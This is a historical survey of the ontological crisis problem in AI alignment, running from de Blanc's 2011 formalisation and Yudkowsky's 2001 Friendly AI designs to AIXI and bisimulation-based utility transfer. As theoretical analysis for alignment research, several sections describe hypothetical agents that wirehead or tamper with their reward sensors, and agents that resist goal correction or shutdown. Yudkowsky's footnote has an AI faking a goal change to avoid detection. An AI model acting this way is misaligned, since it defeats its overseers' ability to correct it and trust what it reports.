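# History of the ontological crisis problem in AI alignment

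## Goals, world models and how a change in one can undo the other

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent comes to use a model of the world in which its goal is not well defined. An agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), named the problem. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Designers write a goal in terms they understand, but a capable system keeps learning and may end up with a model of the world in which those terms refer to nothing.

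### World models, ontologies and utilities

A world model is the internal description of the world that an agent uses to predict what will happen. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the term exactly. For each state an environment can be in and each action open to the agent, there is a true probability of each next state. A world model is any approximation of those probabilities whose error stays under a fixed bound. A delivery robot's model might give a 95 per cent chance that rolling forward from the hallway leads to the kitchen, and a 5 per cent chance that the door is shut.

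An agent can learn such a model without anyone building it in. For finite environments that the agent can fully observe, Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a broad enough range of multi-step goals, with a bounded rate of failure, must have learned one. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, and its next action reveals which it is more likely to reach. From enough such choices, they can estimate the probabilities. If an agent can handle chains of 51 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, its choices give the probability of an event with a 50 per cent chance to within about 0.11. However, the theorem compares the agent's probabilities with the true ones over a single shared list of states, and an ontological crisis begins when that list changes.

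In this literature, an ontology is roughly the list of the kinds of things and states that a world model contains. The robot's ontology includes rooms, doors and parcels, but not air pressure. De Blanc uses "ontology" and "model" interchangeably. Philosophers use the word primarily for a field of study, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* describes, to a first approximation, as the study of what there is. A typical question is whether numbers exist. Craig (1998), in *Ontology*, records a second philosophical use that is closer to the alignment sense, in which a theory's ontology is whatever would have to exist for the theory to be true. In computer science, according to Gruber (2009) in *Ontology (Definition)*, an ontology is a designed vocabulary of classes, attributes and relations for modelling a domain. An ontology in the alignment sense is also used for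 modelling, but it need not be designed, since an agent may learn it from experience, in a form its programmers cannot read.

A utility function assigns each possible state or history of the world a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by how probable each result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg, which may be rotten, into an omelette. Suppose a large omelette is worth 10, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0, and the cook thinks the egg is 90 per cent likely to be fresh. Cracking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and leaving it out has 6, so the cook should crack it. If the chance of freshness were below 60 per cent, the cook should leave it out.

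The cook can calculate the sum because they have a complete list of states (fresh, rotten) and outcomes (large, small, ruined) before starting. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, the cornerstone of modern decision theory, relies on both lists staying fixed.

### The agent that lost its atoms

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its model contains atoms, and temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can write a utility function that is high when the atoms in the region move as they would at, say, 20 degrees, and lower otherwise. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, which predicts better. Atoms are not clearly defined or fundamental objects in the quantum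 picture, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent can still work out how probable each quantum state is after each action, but it has no way to work out how good any of those states is.

Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old ontology and $O_1$ the set in the new one. The utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a real number to each old state. Computing expected utility now requires values of $U$ at states in $O_1$, where $U$ is undefined. The agent cannot rank its plans until it has a rule for transferring utilities from $O_0$ to $O_1$. De Blanc's paper offers one such rule for small models.

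Quantum theory also has a notion of temperature, and someone who knows both theories can relate the old notion to the new one. The agent's utility function doesn't contain this knowledge, because it is defined only in terms of moving atoms and nothing in it indicates that the goal was warmth.

Freezing the ontology would avoid all this, but it would limit the agent. Programmers have to understand the states to which they assign utilities by hand, and de Blanc notes that an agent that can never leave the ontology its programmers understood is not very powerful. Another option is to state the goal at a higher level. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, such as those that include tables and chairs, and that this is why human values survive upheavals in fundamental physics such as quantum mechanics. They concede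 in a footnote that this protection is limited, and that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change radically.

### New facts, new ontologies, new values

An ontology shift is a change in the kinds of things that an agent's world model contains. It is easy to confuse with ordinary learning or with a change of values. Suppose the temperature agent learns that somebody has left a window open. It assigns more probability to states in which the region is cold, and its goal still applies because those states already had utilities. If the owners instead reset the target from 20 degrees to 25, the utilities change while the states and their probabilities stay the same. When the agent adopts the quantum model, its goal has not been changed, but the states to which the goal assigned utilities are no longer in the agent's world model.

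Philosophers make similar distinctions about human decisions. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, distinguish not knowing which outcome will occur from not knowing what the possible outcomes are. Their example is choosing whether to have a child. A prospective parent may never have conceived of a kind of tiredness in which one still functions reasonably well, which adds a value to a familiar variable. Or they may not have realized that the child's sociability will affect how much they enjoy company, which adds a new variable. Steele and Stefánsson call both "awareness growth" and distinguish it from other personal change. This distinction matters because they advise deferring to a future self who differs from the present one only in being more aware.

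Dietrich's example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island, who has either overlooked tsunamis or considered them without asking which direction they might come from. Two earlier models of such cases revised only the probabilities. Dietrich shows that utilities need revising too. Under his rule, outcomes that survive the change keep their order and relative spacing, as temperatures do when converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rule cannot apply when no outcome survives, as Dietrich notes of one of his own examples. It also cannot apply to de Blanc's agent if the agent's quantum model really has dropped every state that the old goal covered.

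Whether a discovery counts as a new fact or a new ontology depends partly on how the agent's models are set up. De Blanc separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in within a model, and then considers dropping the distinction. The agent could be given a single large model with utilities for only some of its states, and extend them to the rest. It would then never change its ontology, but the same problem would remain, because it would still have to assign utilities to states that nobody had valued for it.

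### Goals over inputs, and wireheading

The owners of the temperature agent could avoid defining its goal in terms of atoms by rewarding it whenever a thermometer reads 20. Whatever the agent comes to believe about matter, the reading is still a number that arrives through its sensors. The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

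AIXI works in cycles. It sends out an action $a$ and receives an input in two parts, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. It wants the largest expected total of rewards over its lifetime of $m$ cycles. Since it does not know its environment, it considers every computer program $q$ that would have produced its inputs so far in response to its actions, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024, so short explanations dominate. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for choosing the action in cycle $k$:

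$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum on the right adds the weights of all programs that produce a given sequence of inputs when run on a universal computer $U$. The bracket totals the rewards in that sequence. The alternating sums and maxima average over possible inputs and pick the best action at each later step. No real computer can carry out the calculation, so AIXI serves as a standard to reason about.

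AIXI's formula does not depend on what happens inside a program, such as whether it simulates colliding atoms or a quantum field. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts weight between programs, and the sum of the rewards means the same as before. De Blanc explains that the set of possible input sequences is one aspect of an agent's ontology that does not change.

He still rejects the approach. Builders care about the room's temperature, and the reading is only a proxy for it, produced by equipment that the agent may learn to manipulate. The agent could earn full reward in a freezing room by putting the thermometer in a cup of warm water. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces the word to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure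 centres. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau quantified the argument. They gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's inputs as the agent chooses. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar{r}$ the reward it expects without using it. Setting the box to show a constant reward of 1 has an expected value above $p$. Leaving the box alone has an expected value below $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if $p > 1/(2 - \bar{r})$, and may use it at lower probabilities. If the agent expects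 half the maximum reward without using the box, this threshold is two-thirds.

Agents with goals other than reward can also use the delusion box to satisfy them. An agent whose goal is to see a particular string of observations will have the box display that string, and one whose goal is to predict its inputs will have the box make them predictable. Of the four designs that Ring and Orseau compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the part of the world the agent hasn't yet learned about. However, an agent that seeks knowledge is little help to an owner who wants it to keep a room warm.

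*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace every reward reading with a number of about 10<sup>16</sup>. Its programmers added the tile to illustrate the logic, so it is not evidence of how systems in ordinary use will behave. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the only rational course for an agent that truly maximises reward, and that such an agent would also have reason to stop people from switching it off. Both conclusions depend on the agent actually maximising future reward, which researchers would have to establish separately for any trained system.

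Usage of the word "wireheading" varies a little. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to interference with the program that computes the reward or with its output, and uses "feedback tampering" for influencing how people train or update the program. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. An agent that heats only the air around the thermometer hacks its reward while the thermometer works as designed, and a better-chosen measurement would stop it. If the agent instead rewires the thermometer, it corrupts the measurement itself, and the remedy is to design the system so that the reward signal stays out of the agent's control.

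*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility from the agent's model of its environment instead of from its raw inputs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related design by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its current utility function to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan. A plan to tamper with the thermometer then scores badly, because the room stays cold. They observe that this removes the wireheading problem, but someone has to specify a utility function over outcomes in the world. Those outcomes are states in a world model, which can change.

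### A looser definition

Many readers learn the term from the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has published much of this literature. The entry defines an ontological crisis as what any agent, "human or not", goes through when its model of reality changes. Its main example is a believer who loses faith in God, finds their old motives obsolete and has to rebuild their preferences.

De Blanc also held that people face ontological crises, and hoped that AI builders could learn from how people reinterpret their values. The wiki's definition is looser because it requires only a change of model, even if every goal stays well defined. By de Blanc's standard, the believer's case may or may not count as a crisis. If their every aim was to do God's will, those aims no longer make sense, but if they could always picture a world without God and knew what they would want in it, they have only learned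 a fact. The Alignment Forum, a sister site, has a copy of the entry on its *Ontological Crisis* page, and the revision history there includes an early wording that treated an artificial agent's ontology as a utility function. Editors were right to remove it, since the problem arises only because one can change without the other.

In 2001, before the problem had its name, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, proposed external reference semantics, under which an AI treats its stated goals as uncertain descriptions of something outside itself. De Blanc's paper followed in 2011. Around 2014 to 2016, researchers at MIRI worked on ontology identification, the problem of tying a goal to the intended things in a world model whose form is not known in advance. Their test case was a diamond-making agent. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong described model splintering, in which concepts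 or goals become underdefined when one imperfect model replaces another. The same year John Wentworth set out the pointers problem, which is how to get an AI to act on the things a person values when the person only infers those things and never observes them directly. In 2021 work began on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. In the years to 2026, researchers tested whether the concepts people use to state their goals can be found in trained neural networks.

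## Early Friendly AI writing on what an AI's goals refer to, 2001 to 2010

Programmers can misstate a goal, and an AI that treats their statement as final will keep the mistake. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a design meant to prevent this. He calls an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. Such an AI has supergoals, which it values for their own sake, and subgoals, which it values only because it predicts they will lead to supergoals. Any competent AI can learn from new information that a subgoal is mistaken, and Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to use new information to correct its supergoals too.

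In one of the book's cautionary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It refuses all correction because an AI with different goals would make fewer copies. A patched version has the higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goal system, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain. In the version that Yudkowsky recommends, the AI considers that it may have misunderstood and asks, because checking takes ten seconds and a wrong guess could obliterate the Midwest.

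### A concept, a description or something outside

External reference semantics is the part of the design that makes the AI ask. Under it, an AI's supergoals are, in Yudkowsky's words, "hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of Friendliness". He compares three ways an AI that can examine its own thoughts might conceive of its goal. The temperature agent can illustrate them.

Suppose the agent is trying to achieve whatever its concept "good temperature" contains, and it considers replacing "20 degrees" in that concept with "any temperature". It predicts that the room would then always match the concept, so it rates the plan highly. Yudkowsky classes this as wireheading, because "the indicator of success has replaced success itself". Unlike Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which corrupts an agent's inputs, this plan changes the standard that the agent compares its thermometer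 reading with.

If the goal is instead a fixed description, such as "this room is at 20 degrees", editing the concept no longer helps, because the agent judges every future by the description it holds today, and a freezing room doesn't match it. But the same reasoning leads the agent to resist its owners if they decide they would like 25 degrees. Yudkowsky generalises this to an AI with supergoals G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers want to delete G3. If the AI stops them, it expects its future self to pursue and fulfil all three goals. If it lets them go ahead, it expects only G1 and G2 to be fulfilled, so it stops them. Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that an AI might change its goals if somebody would otherwise destroy it, although it would do better to fake the change if it could avoid detection.

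Under external reference semantics, the agent is trying to achieve something outside itself that "this room is at 20 degrees" approximately describes. A request for 25 degrees is useful information about that goal, so the agent has a reason to want it. Rewriting the description does not help the agent achieve the goal. Yudkowsky compares this with ordinary beliefs. An AI might be able to edit its concept of the sky from blue to green, but it should not expect the sky to change colour.

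### What a programmer's word is worth

In the simplest form of the design, the AI believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and it treats what they type as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is considering an action X that is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds.

| | Programmer types "X is Friendly" | Programmer types "X is unFriendly" | Programmer types nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
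| Worlds where X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Resulting chance that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

Once the AI reads "X is Friendly", only the worlds in the first column remain possible, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of those 72,100. The odds give the same answer. The programmer types this sentence in 80 per cent of the worlds where it is true and in 1 per cent of those where it is false, so the AI is 80 times as likely to read it if X is Friendly. Multiplying the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 80 gives 720 to 1, or 99.86 per cent. Even silence is slight evidence that X is Friendly, because programmers in the example are quicker to object than to praise.

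The arithmetic also shows why the AI gains nothing by forcing a programmer to approve. If the AI would make the programmer say "X is Friendly" whether or not X was Friendly, the statement would be equally likely in both cases, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

This approach works only if the numbers attached to supergoals are probabilities about something real. A programmer could give each supergoal a strength that certain events raise or lower, but Yudkowsky warns that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." In such an AI, those events would be the real goal, and the AI would have reason to bring them about itself.

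### Is 81 per cent exact?

When the AI evaluates a plan, it has to allow for the possibility that the plan may not produce a future that fits the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that the description may be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, a future has a 90 per cent chance of fitting a description that is 90 per cent likely to be correct. He multiplies the two to get an 81 per cent chance that the future is Friendly.

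That figure leaves something out, because a future can turn out Friendly even if the description was wrong. Let $F$ mean that the future fits the description, $C$ that the description is correct, and $G$ that the future really is Friendly. When the description is correct, $F$ and $G$ coincide, so

$$P(G) = P(F \text{ and } C) + P(G \text{ and not } C).$$

If $F$ and $C$ are independent, the first term is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second is 0.1 × $g$, where $g$ is the chance that the future is Friendly given that the description is wrong. Yudkowsky's 81 per cent is therefore right only if $g$ is zero, and is otherwise too low. If $g$ is one half, the total is 86 per cent, and it can be at most 91 per cent. Without independence, $P(F \text{ and } C)$ can be lower than 0.81. It falls to 0.80 if the future never misses the description in the same cases where the description is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks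 a single probability for a whole description is too crude, and would give its parts separate ones. A description that is wrong in one clause may still pick out mostly good futures, so a $g$ of zero looks too pessimistic.

The missing term makes little difference to most choices, since doubt about the description usually affects all the options equally. It matters when an action would cut the AI off from its programmers. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that does not know whether Friendliness is X or Y. It has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. Asking is therefore worth up to 40 per cent of the difference in value between a right choice and a wrong one. The AI accepts correction because it values the answer without knowing what it will be.

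### Philosophical crises

An AI that learns its goals from its programmers has to trust them, and it trusts them partly because they told it to. Yudkowsky considers this circular but harmless as long as the programmers are in fact reliable. However, if the AI reads about human nature and concludes that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers have badly overstated their confidence in everything, nothing they type can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent, which is slightly less than the 99.86 per cent in the earlier example.

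Honest mistakes do limited damage, because a programmer who is wrong about one question may still be right about how to detect errors. But an AI that catches its programmers lying about something basic has to suspect everything else they told it, including that it could trust them, and perhaps its own source code as well. This is Yudkowsky's main example of a philosophical crisis, which he defines as an entity getting "shocked loose of a chunk of core philosophy". For an AI, this happens when it meets a moral dilemma unlike anything the programmers prepared it for, or discovers a human error basic enough to invalidate almost everything it was taught. He adds that the AI's reasoning is sound, and that a person who could follow it would begin to have the same crisis.

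De Blanc's ontological crisis resembles a philosophical crisis in that an AI reasons well, learns something true and finds that its goals no longer guide it. But a philosophical crisis destroys the AI's trust in the source of its goals, while an ontological crisis leaves the goals with nothing to apply to. Either can occur without the other. Even if the temperature agent's programmers are honest, its goal will refer to atoms that are missing from its model once it adopts quantum physics. An AI that catches its programmers in a lie may go on using the same physics. Yudkowsky's phrase about unforeseen dilemmas is broad enough to include an ontology shift, but his examples (a lie, a buried prejudice, the discovery of an objective morality) all concern whether the programmers were right.

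### Asking why the programmers wanted it

Yudkowsky made two further proposals for an AI whose instructions don't cover a situation. He called one shaper/anchor semantics. A shaper is anything that helps produce a person's goals, from a principle such as moral equality to the habit of expecting decisions to have reasons. The AI is supposed to learn the shapers as well as the goals, so that it can predict what its programmers would say about new cases and notice when a goal rests on a factual error.

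His illustration is a traffic-control AI that has received thousands of separate instructions, each telling it to get one numbered vehicle to its destination at 40 miles an hour. Before the programmers can give an instruction for vehicle 4,145, a falling refrigerator hits them all. If the AI assigns a 10 per cent chance that its goal stays the same over time, and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would have said "40" again, it has a 1 per cent reason to move the vehicle. That is enough for it to act, because it has no reason not to. The AI would do better to learn that the programmers had a general rule about vehicles in mind, and better still to learn why they had that rule.

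An anchor marks a goal that the programmers believe in but cannot fully explain. It refers to whatever was happening in a programmer's brain when they made the decision, which Yudkowsky stresses is a physical fact the AI could in principle investigate.

The other proposal, causal validity semantics, extends the same attitude to the AI's whole design. If an AI tries to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r", it deletes the "q" because the letter came from outside its plan. Yudkowsky wants the AI to treat its programmers' slips, bugs and bad designs the same way, as accidents that made what they built differ from what they intended. The AI would then try to become what they should have written, even if that meant abandoning part of its architecture. Where neither its supergoals nor its shapers settle a question, it would make the decision its programmers would make, or the one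 an idealised human would ask it to make.

This rests on a rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". Yudkowsky admits that the rule cannot always hold, because there were no valid causes on the early Earth, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. He says he is still "slightly shaky" on part of the answer to this problem, and he calls his general conclusion, reached in April 2001, very tentative.

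### Could the design survive an ontology shift?

External reference semantics handles uncertainty about which description is correct. An ontology shift raises a more basic problem, because the agent may be unable to tell whether a future fits the description. The 81 per cent calculation began with a 90 per cent chance that a future fits the description, but that chance is undefined once the temperature agent adopts its quantum model.

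One could tell the agent to count every such future as a failure to fit. The first term of the equation would then be zero for every plan, and the plans would differ only in $P(G \text{ and not } C)$, the chance that they are good in some way the description missed. The agent knows almost nothing specific about what was missed, except that it can find out more by asking the programmers. That makes it considerably better than an agent with a fixed description, which would have no reason to ask. But the programmers will answer in their own vocabulary. If they say "we want the room to feel warm", the agent still has to work out which quantum states contain a room, people and a feeling of warmth.

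Learning the programmers' reasons makes this easier, but some difficulty remains. Suppose the traffic AI comes to model the city as flows of traffic and stops representing individual vehicles. "Get vehicle 4,145 to its destination" no longer refers to anything in its model, but if it knows that people wanted to get to work, it can look for a way of managing the flows that gets them there. It must still be able to find the people in its new model. Under causal validity semantics, the AI can sensibly ask what the programmers would have written if they had known about that model. The owners in de Blanc's example would presumably still want a warm room after they understood quantum physics. To predict this, the AI would need to know how people carry an idea like warmth from one theory to another, and Yudkowsky gives no procedure for doing so. Anchors come closest, since they pick out a moment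 in somebody's brain without first describing what the person wanted. The AI would still have to work out from that moment what the person wanted, in terms it could act on.

The book's glossary confirms that Yudkowsky was not yet thinking about the problem in de Blanc's terms. He defines "ontology" there as the basic level of reality. Ours, he writes, involves quarks, spacetime and probability amplitudes, while that of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, consists of live cells, dead cells and the rules for updating them. On this definition, an AI that gives up classical physics learns what the world's ontology is, but the ontology itself does not shift. De Blanc later used the word for the agent's model of the world, which can change while the world stays the same.

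A different entry, "granularity horizon", is closer to the later problem. It concerns how finely a mind needs to model something. Yudkowsky remarks that a change of scale or detail can essentially change the data's format, and he wants an AI's methods of thought to withstand such changes. However, his examples concern vision and the amount of computation required, and he does not ask what happens to a goal stated in the old format.

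So Yudkowsky had solved half of the later problem. His AI would treat a goal that had stopped making sense as a faulty description and look for a better one, but it had no rule for producing that description in a new ontology. He also briefly considered an AI left with no valid goals, and hoped that its programmers would have prepared it to shut down in an orderly way.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

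Yudkowsky defended the design in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a post on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. He said he had wanted a strategy that would always work, whatever problem he could imagine. He illustrated it with a conversation in which a programmer asks an AI called Aileen to notice that the programmers in the book's failure stories are all horrified by what they have made. Human horror is useful evidence if people can see what has gone wrong, but an AI can change its world model without anybody noticing, and then nobody will be horrified until it acts.

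*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated his account of what Friendliness is. Roughly, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This describes the AI's target in more detail, but to use it, an AI would have to identify people and their wishes in its world model, and keep identifying them when the model changed.

Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who later wrote *Model-based Utility Functions*, disagreed about what a learned goal refers to. Hibbard had proposed training an AI to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In June 2006 they argued on SL4 about whether the objection applied to learning from examples in general. Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem. Hibbard also argued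 that a superintelligence would recognise expressions more accurately than people do, and so would never mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Photographs of smiling people fit both "happy person" and "smile-shaped thing", and the photographs don't show which category the AI should value. Hibbard is surely right that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but its goal could still be about the wrong one, since an AI may understand a distinction perfectly well and have no reason to care about it.

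The smiley faces are nevertheless a different problem from de Blanc's. An AI can describe a tiny smile-shaped object with concepts it already has, and its goal assigns that object a value, though not the value its programmers would want. Better training examples might help with that, but the temperature agent may already have learned exactly what its programmers meant. Its goal is defined in concepts the agent no longer uses, so the goal assigns no value to anything in the new model.

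Another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, bears on external reference semantics more directly. He describes coming to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow region of what is possible. On this view, he writes, it is no longer clear what people mean by an AI realising that its goals are not what its programmers meant. A machine that steers towards one outcome does not check whether somebody intended a different one unless its design makes it do so. The essay therefore rules out the hope that an AI whose goal has lost its meaning will return to its programmers' intentions by default. It does not refute the 2001 proposal, which was an attempt to design an AI that would check.

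Few known texts from before 2011 discuss ontology shifts directly. No known SL4 post states the problem, although the list's large archive may contain one. De Blanc thanks Roko Mijic, a writer on LessWrong, for discussions in 2009, so they probably discussed the idea about two years before the paper. No known text by Mijic sets it out, and the acknowledgement does not specify what each of them contributed.

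## The 2011 paper that named and formalised the problem

In May 2011 de Blanc proposed a rule for restating a goal in a new ontology. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had no such rule. De Blanc's covers only a small class of models. His paper cites only one other work, an introduction to AIXI, and he says he wants to start work on the subject rather than settle it.

De Blanc's method translates a utility function that programmers have written by hand, for an ontology they understand, into a different ontology. In practice, he expects an agent to spread its belief over many ontologies, which a programmer might specify compactly as members of one family. The programmer would write utilities for one of them, and software would translate these into all the others before the agent started running. Such an agent would avoid a crisis as long as every ontology it came to use was in the family. In the paper,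 he considers only an old ontology, $O_0$, and a new one, $O_1$.

### Finite state models

Both ontologies are finite state models, which have a limited number of states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The next state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state. Both the next state and the reading can be partly random.

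De Blanc writes a model as a set of matrices. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$, where the superscript is a label, not a power. Each column of $T^x$ stands for a state the agent might be in and lists the probability of each next state. The output matrix $A$ also has a column for each state, which lists the probability of each sensor reading in that state.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the table below, the first four rows of numbers form the matrix for moving left, $T_0^L$, and the last three form the sensor matrix, $A_0$.

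| | Agent in square 1 | Agent in square 2 | Agent in square 3 | Agent in square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving left leads to square 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving left leads to square 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving left leads to square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moving left leads to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor shows "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor shows "neither end" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor shows "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

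The third column of $T_0^L$ has its 1 in the second row, because moving left from the third square leads to the second. The middle columns of $A_0$ are identical because the two middle squares look the same. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

### A map from new states to old ones

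To value the new states, de Blanc looks for a function $\phi$ that maps each new state to an old one, because only the old states have utilities. The agent then gives each new state the utility of its corresponding old state. Mathematicians write this combined rule as $U \circ \phi$, which means applying $\phi$ first and then $U$.

A new state may have no exact counterpart, so $\phi$ can divide it among several old states by giving each a probability. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over old states $r$:

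$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r).$$

If $\phi$ divides a new state 70 to 30 between old states worth 1 and 0, the new state is worth 0.7. These probabilities reflect a poor fit between the two models, not the agent's uncertainty. An agent in the middle of the five squares may know exactly where it is, and $\phi$ may still divide that square between two old ones because a four-square corridor has no middle square. De Blanc averages the old values as if the agent faced a gamble, but doesn't argue for this step.

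He sets three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming states makes no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, which means that they are identical apart from the names of their states, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, matching each state with its exact counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

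De Blanc concedes that the rule for isomorphic models may look irrelevant, since nobody needs to switch to an identical model. He includes it as a special case of the rule for nearly isomorphic models. He expects the old and new models to be nearly isomorphic because both describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This is plausible when a corridor turns out to be one square longer, but classical and quantum physics predict almost the same thermometer readings for a warm room while describing its state in very different ways.

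### Simulating each model with the other

De Blanc measures how close $\phi$ comes to an isomorphism by combining two existing ideas, bisimulation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Two systems are bisimilar if each can imitate the other step by step. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes bisimulation as a precise definition of when two environments "share the same structure".

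The test needs a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. To predict what action $x$ will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with $\phi$, predict the result there, and translate that result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the maps are good, the answer will be close to the new model's prediction, so $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should approximate $T_1^x$. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$. The readings need no translation because de Blanc assumes that both models use the same ones.

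Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the cost of using one probability distribution, $Q$, when another, $P$, is true:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads a 90 per cent chance, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if an outcome has zero probability under $Q$ but not under $P$. De Blanc compares two matrices by adding the divergences between their corresponding columns. He treats each model's own predictions as true and the translated predictions as approximations.

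The method then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in M} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x \in M} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $M$ is the set of actions. This corrects an apparent slip in the paper, which prints the sensor terms as $D(A_1 \| \phi^{-1}A_0\phi)$ and $D(A_0 \| \phi A_1\phi^{-1})$. Those products do not exist in the corridor example, where $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns and $A_0$ has three rows, because matrices can be multiplied only when these numbers match. The terms above follow de Blanc's explanation in the text.

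Computer scientists had used similar methods, usually for Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In these models, a tiny change in a reward or a probability can destroy an exact bisimulation. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason researchers replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states. In 2010, Castro and Precup used such distances to transfer an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, from one model to another. *BIFROST* (2026), which concerns moving policies from simulation to the real world, cites a recent version of this method that works between any two Markov decision processes and gives tighter guarantees about the transfer.

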